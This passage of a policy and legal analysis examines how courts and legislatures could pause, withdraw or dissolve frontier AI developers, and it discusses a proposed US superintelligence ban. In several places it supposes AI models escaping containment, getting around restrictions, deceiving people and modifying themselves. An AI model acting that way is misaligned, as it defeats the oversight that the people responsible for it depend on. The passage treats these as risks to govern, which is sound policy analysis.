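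Florida's request is most vulnerable to a free speech defence where it deals with how ChatGPT talks. A court that barred ChatGPT from using the word "I" would be dictating wording, and OpenAI could fairly ask why a clear notice that ChatGPT is a machine would not be enough. The lead paint companies also tried a free speech defence, but it failed because their advertisements had misleadingly implied that the paint was safe indoors. The defence would work no better for OpenAI if it gave false assurances about its safeguards.

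Courts are most reluctant to stop someone from publishing. In 1979 a federal judge barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper had published similar material. An order against publishing an AI research paper would face the same resistance, and an order against releasing model weights would be useless once people had downloaded them. Training a frontier model, by contrast, requires large data centres that a court can identify and inspect, so a judge can regulate how a company runs them without restricting what anyone publishes.

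## Obligations to wind down

An order to stop training leaves a developer's staff, customers and existing models in place. People who want a developer "shut down" may want only to stop training, or they may want to end a product, a research programme or the company itself, and each of these requires a different legal power.

### Five obligations and who could impose them

| Obligation | What stops | Who could impose it today |
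|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Training or a service, for a time | A court, by injunction |
| Withdrawing a model | One model, though work on its successors may continue | A court; the Federal Trade Commission, usually by settlement; the European Commission, for the EU market |
| Ending a line of research | One kind of work, for good | Congress, by passing a law; a court, if the work breaks existing law |
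| Selling off a business | The company's ownership of it, but not the business | A court in an antitrust or bankruptcy case |
| Dissolving the company | The company, but not necessarily its products | A court in the state where it is incorporated, usually at the attorney general's request |

OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 were voluntary, and no American agency has clear authority to order one. A bill from Representative Ted Lieu and colleagues from both parties would provide that authority. According to Lieu's office, the bill would generally cover systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at companies earning at least $500 million a year from them. A company that ignored an emergency shutdown order could owe up to $20 million a day, about a seventh of OpenAI's daily sales. A company determined to continue could therefore afford to disobey for some time.

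Companies routinely withdraw models. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, with about two weeks' notice, because few customers still chose it. Plaintiffs in several lawsuits blame the model for users' deaths, so its removal may protect people. The removal had no effect on scaling, because OpenAI was already selling newer models.

Governments often end a line of research by refusing to fund it. From 2014 to 2017, the United States withheld funding from certain experiments that could make influenza, SARS and MERS viruses more dangerous. Withholding government funding would not stop frontier developers, because they spend investors' money. The nonprofits' suit asks a judge to stop research on self-improving AI, but a statute would be a much firmer basis for stopping it.

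Courts order companies to sell businesses mainly to restore competition, as when AT&T gave up its local telephone companies in 1984. A forced sale is a poor way to deal with a dangerous model, because the buyer would then have the same dangerous model.

### When a state can dissolve a company

Delaware's attorney general can ask a court to revoke the charter of a corporation that has abused its powers. OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated there. California can sue a Delaware company for what the company does in California, but cannot dissolve it.

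Courts are reluctant to dissolve large organisations. In 2020 New York's attorney general tried to dissolve the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, alleging that its leaders had spent its money on themselves. In 2022 a judge refused to allow what he called the "corporate death penalty", because the alleged misconduct had mainly hurt the association and its members and the state could seek milder remedies. A developer that endangered outsiders would be a better candidate for dissolution, but a court would still ask why an injunction or new directors would not be enough.

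State action could realistically lead to new directors at OpenAI, because a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of the main business. The foundation held about a quarter of the shares after the 2025 restructuring. State attorneys general supervise charities' assets and can ask a court to remove charity directors who misuse those assets or abandon the charity's purpose. The foundation's purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits humanity, so its directors could justify closing a dangerous project even if the shares lost value. If the foundation itself closed, its assets would have to go to another charity with a similar purpose. No charity controls Anthropic, so a state could not use these powers to replace its directors.

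### The steps of winding down a developer

If an authority ordered a frontier developer to close over a year, the company would first stop its training runs and every agent working in them. An abandoned run leaves saved copies of a half-trained model, which staff would have to find and secure. They should also keep the monitoring on until the last agent has stopped.

Deleting the model weights immediately would prevent theft or a secret sale, but it would also destroy evidence. A family suing over a death might need to test how the model responds to someone in distress, and investigators might need to reproduce an incident in which the model escaped. It would be better to delete all the working copies, including any on the servers of cloud companies that resell the models, and leave one encrypted copy with a court-appointed custodian until the claims are resolved. The custodian should also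 take the training code and data, since a buyer with both and enough chips could train a similar model.

Customers could keep the service for a while, because a developer can run its existing models without training new ones. If it ran them for six more months, a hospital that uses one to draft letters would have time to test a replacement. Some individuals would find the change harder. When OpenAI abruptly replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, so many users protested that it restored the model for paying customers within days. If the model on sale is itself dangerous, customers would get much less notice.

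To close safely, a company also needs its security engineers to be the last to leave. They could easily find other jobs, so the company would have to pay them to stay. Researchers could take everything they know straight to a rival, because California does not enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor.

Computing contracts may be a developer's largest debts. In November 2025 Sam Altman put OpenAI's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. A bankrupt developer could abandon such contracts, but its suppliers could then claim damages from the same limited funds as the people its models had harmed. The chips would remain, and their owners would look for another customer, quite possibly another AI developer.

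Paying later claims is the last step in winding down, but the company has to set that money aside at the start, before it pays suppliers and shareholders. In Delaware, a dissolved company can ask a court to approve a reserve for claims that are likely to arise within five years of dissolution, or up to ten if the court thinks it necessary. Someone might misuse stolen model weights after that period, and the reserve could also prove far too small, as the Johns-Manville asbestos trust did.

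### Why nobody can recall published weights

A developer can lock up or delete weights only if it has kept them private. Weights are computer files, so once a developer publishes them, anyone can download an exact copy, run it offline and pass it on. The developer has no complete list of who holds copies and no way to switch them off. In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b, a model of about 65 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

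The licence for that model is irrevocable. A stricter licence would let a developer sue the users it could identify, but would not help it find the others. Users can also remove much of a model's safety training with a little further training.

A model's weights can spread even when its developer tries to limit access. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them publicly online. A court can order a website to take such files down, which makes new copies harder to get but doesn't remove the copies people already have.

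### US orders to delete models

The Federal Trade Commission has required several companies to delete models. Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app, used customers' pictures to develop face recognition and misled some customers about it. In a 2021 settlement, it agreed to delete the models and algorithms it had built with those pictures. The next year WW, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to delete models built from data that its weight-loss app had collected from children without their parents' permission. It also paid a $1.5 million penalty.

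These orders stop a company from keeping the benefit of data it had no right to use. Nobody paid the companies for the lost models, and customers could easily find other photo and diet apps. The same reasoning would not cover a lawfully trained model that turned out to be dangerous.

The FTC has not required anyone to delete a frontier model either. Authors who sued Anthropic over pirated books settled in 2025 for $1.5 billion and the destruction of the pirated files, and Anthropic kept its models. Given the choice, many claimants will prefer money to the deletion of a very expensive model.

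### 3M's exit from PFAS

PFAS are synthetic chemicals that resist heat, water and grease and hardly break down in nature. Studies link some of them to cancer and other diseases. In December 2022 the American manufacturer 3M announced that it would stop making them by the end of 2025. Regulators were tightening their limits and thousands of claimants were suing, but no court had ordered the company to stop. In 2023 3M agreed to pay American water suppliers at least $10.3 billion towards testing and cleaning drinking water, thereby paying for much of the earlier damage as well as for its own exit.

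3M could afford to stop making PFAS because they brought in about $1.3 billion a year, less than 4% of its sales. An order to wind down frontier AI could be costly for Google and Meta, but they could survive on advertising. The same order could put OpenAI and Anthropic out of business because they sell little else.

Some of 3M's customers had substitutes for PFAS, but others, including chipmakers that used its coolants, found the chemicals hard to replace. In an earlier exit, 3M announced in 2000 that it would stop making PFOA, one of the oldest PFAS. DuPont still wanted PFOA to make Teflon, so it built a factory in North Carolina to produce what it had been buying from 3M.

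### *Milieudefensie v. Shell*

The Dutch case against Shell is the closest precedent for making one company cut back a lawful activity that is dangerous mainly because a whole industry does it. In 2021 a court in The Hague ordered Shell to reduce its net carbon emissions by 45% from 2019 levels by 2030, including emissions from the fuel its customers burn. The court called those emissions a "very serious threat" to people in the Netherlands (DutchNews.nl, 2024). Shell argued that competitors would supply whatever it stopped selling, but the judges held that this did not relieve it of responsibility for its own part.

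An appeals court overturned the order in November 2024. It agreed that Shell had to reduce its emissions, but the judges could not determine a precise percentage, according to Insurance Journal (2026). They also reasoned that Shell could meet a target by no longer reselling other companies' fuel, but that competitors would take over that trade and total emissions would not fall.

Milieudefensie, the environmental group that brought the case, appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which held a hearing on 22 May 2026. Shell still has a duty to cut its emissions, as Milieudefensie (2026) emphasises in its account of the hearing, but the appeals court rejected all of the group's claims, as Shell (2026) emphasises. The Supreme Court will consider whether the lower court applied the law correctly and gave adequate reasons. Chambers' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026) puts the likely date of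 the judgment in the second or third quarter of 2027. Until then, no order requires Shell to cut its emissions by a particular amount.

A request for a court order making an AI developer scale more slowly would face the same problems. No evidence shows how much slower would be safe, and a rival could take over the work. An order to fix containment wouldn't require the court to set a percentage for the slowdown, and a developer that complies can keep its place in the market.

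### Germany's coal exit

A German law of 2020 requires the last coal-fired power station to close by 2038. The plants had permits and were operating legally, so the state agreed to pay for the closures. The two main brown coal producers could receive up to €4.35 billion, with €2.6 billion for RWE and €1.75 billion for LEAG. Owners of hard coal plants named the payment they would accept to close, and in the first auction the state bought out 4.8 gigawatts of capacity for about €317 million. The government also promised up to €40 billion for the coal regions and support for older workers until they could draw their pensions.

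The European Commission spent years examining whether the brown coal payments were too generous, because cheap renewable energy and the rising price of carbon might have closed some plants anyway. It approved the payments to RWE at the end of 2023.

Electricity from wind, sun or gas can replace electricity from coal, and Germany gave itself 18 years to make the change. It still had to bring some coal plants back in 2022, after Russia cut off most of its gas. Closing plants also risked moving emissions abroad, because European power companies need a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, and a closed German plant's permits could allow another plant to emit more. German law therefore provides for cancelling those permits.

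### Whether the public should pay an AI developer to stop

Germany compensated companies for the end of a lawful business, while the FTC paid nothing for models built on misused data. A legislature could make the same distinction. A developer would have a weak claim to public money if it had deceived regulators or ignored its own failed tests, and a better one if it had obeyed every rule, especially if officials had encouraged it to build.

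The US Constitution probably would not require the government to compensate AI developers if Congress banned a type of training. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), a brewer's buildings had lost most of their value after the state banned alcohol. The Supreme Court held that Kansas owed him nothing, because the state had forbidden a use it considered harmful and had not taken the property for itself. A company would have a much stronger claim to compensation if the government made it hand over its model weights for official use.

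Congress might compensate developers anyway to win support for the law. But if payments were based on what each company has built, the companies that had scaled furthest would receive the most, and a developer might be tempted to start another expensive training run before the deadline. Paying for staff retraining and help for customers who depend on their systems would not create that temptation.

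### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The most far-reaching American proposal would combine several of these obligations. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban building or deploying superintelligence, defined as a system that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

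The bill would also immediately pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more computing operations (Stan, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, 2026). The threshold is low by current standards, since outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about twice that. The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI. It would also have to submit its plans before development and get approval before public release (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026).

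A further provision bans any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that could lead to superintelligence. The bill lists six such traits, and any one is enough for a ban. They include the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, get around restrictions and hack into computers, help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive people, and modify its own functions. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article, points out that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even internally.

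The bill seems to cover existing models, since its sponsors said that today's models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. Reason also cites a METR estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Casar says that the bill would not pause all AI, and it would leave many weaker systems alone, but it could require the leading developers to withdraw current products as well as delay new ones. A ban on possession would also apply to people who have downloaded model weights, most of whom the government could not find.

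Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and Reason notes that the criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations. Sanders and Casar's summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, published before the full text, also called for the supervised destruction of banned systems and a "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk, a government technology news site, explains that this means forced dissolution and the loss of the company's charter. The penalty would give the federal government a power that now belongs mainly to the states.

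### Objections to the bill

The bill's wording is a serious weakness. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* argues that a ban has to apply before any harm occurs, so legislators should forbid concrete precursors with clear thresholds, as nuclear treaties do. The bill lists precursors, but lawyers could argue for years about what "greatly accelerate" research means. The trait of deceiving humans is even broader, since almost any chatbot can write a convincing lie on request. The computing threshold is much clearer but only a rough guide to danger.

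Others object that the ban is permanent. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) supports an AI agency and accepts that a temporary pause, perhaps for several years, may be necessary, but opposes a permanent ban by one country. Roll Call reported that Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI called for "a more measured approach". Seven weeks later, his group joined the nonprofits' suit for a freeze. Supporting the suit is compatible with his call for a more measured approach, because a judge can lift an injunction when the facts change, while only Congress can repeal a statute.

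Several employees of AI companies support the bill. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, said that an existential catastrophe was the most likely result of the current path, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). But he called a ban an improvement only "for the foreseeable future". The main reason for the ban would disappear if researchers learned to control such systems reliably, so a law that expired after a few years unless Congress renewed it would be easier to defend.

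The pause lasts until the new department is fully staffed, so a president who disliked the department could prolong the pause by not appointing anyone.

### The bill's prospects

The bill had little chance in the Republican Congress of 2026. Sanders will have a Senate majority behind him when he tries again in January, according to *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026). He had called AI a national emergency in a Senate speech in early December, saying he would "rather be safe than sorry", though Gioino notes that only the president can formally declare one. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) cites a Politico poll in which about two in three Americans saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity.

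Public concern is unlikely to be enough to pass the bill. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome opposition, and President Trump could veto this one. He told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Casar has since proposed a "skinny bill" that would deal only with AI that improves itself, and thinks it might attract some Republicans. The new bill would need to define self-improvement, a term that appears only once in the current bill and is not defined there.

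### Lost benefits and proportionality

The technology think tank ITIF (2026) called a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake" because better systems could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. How much of this the public would lose depends on the obligation. A pause in training delays further improvements but lets people keep using existing models, while a ban that also covers existing models takes away help that people already use.

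Some scientific AI could continue under the proposed pause. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins and helped its creators win a Nobel Prize, needed thousands of times less computing power than the bill's threshold. Specialised tools like this cannot do everything scientists use general-purpose models for, but a pause on the largest systems need not stop medical research.

Proportionality means imposing no more than the danger requires. A fault that engineers can repair, such as a gap in a sandbox, justifies a pause until an independent test shows that the repair works. Ending a line of research needs evidence that no available precaution would make it safe enough. Dissolving a company makes sense only if its owners and managers have repeatedly deceived the authorities or defied milder orders, and a court would still need a separate plan for the company's model weights.

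### Where the work would go

Suppose that closing one developer prevents 100 risky training runs a year, but rivals use its former staff and chips to carry out 60 more. There are then 40 fewer risky runs a year, which means fewer escapes if the rivals are just as careful. But if each of their runs is twice as likely to end in an escape, their 60 runs can be expected to produce as many escapes as 120 of the original developer's, so the closure increases the risk. This is a specific form of the race defence, and a rule binding every American developer would answer most of it within the United States.

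Work could still move abroad. ITIF argues that an American ban would give China an advantage without removing the risks. The bill would require the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements, but the domestic pause would take effect with or without them. Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei have both said they would be open to slowing down if others did too, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, a release from Senator Bernie Sanders' office about a separate bill. Congress can make only American companies meet that condition.

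A wind-down law could limit how much of a closed developer's work moves elsewhere in the United States by controlling what happens to its computers. Germany cancelled its coal plants' emissions permits so that other polluters could not use them. Congress could similarly require data centre owners to offer the freed capacity first to hospitals, universities and other users that do not train frontier models. Congress could do much less about the researchers, who would be free to work elsewhere.
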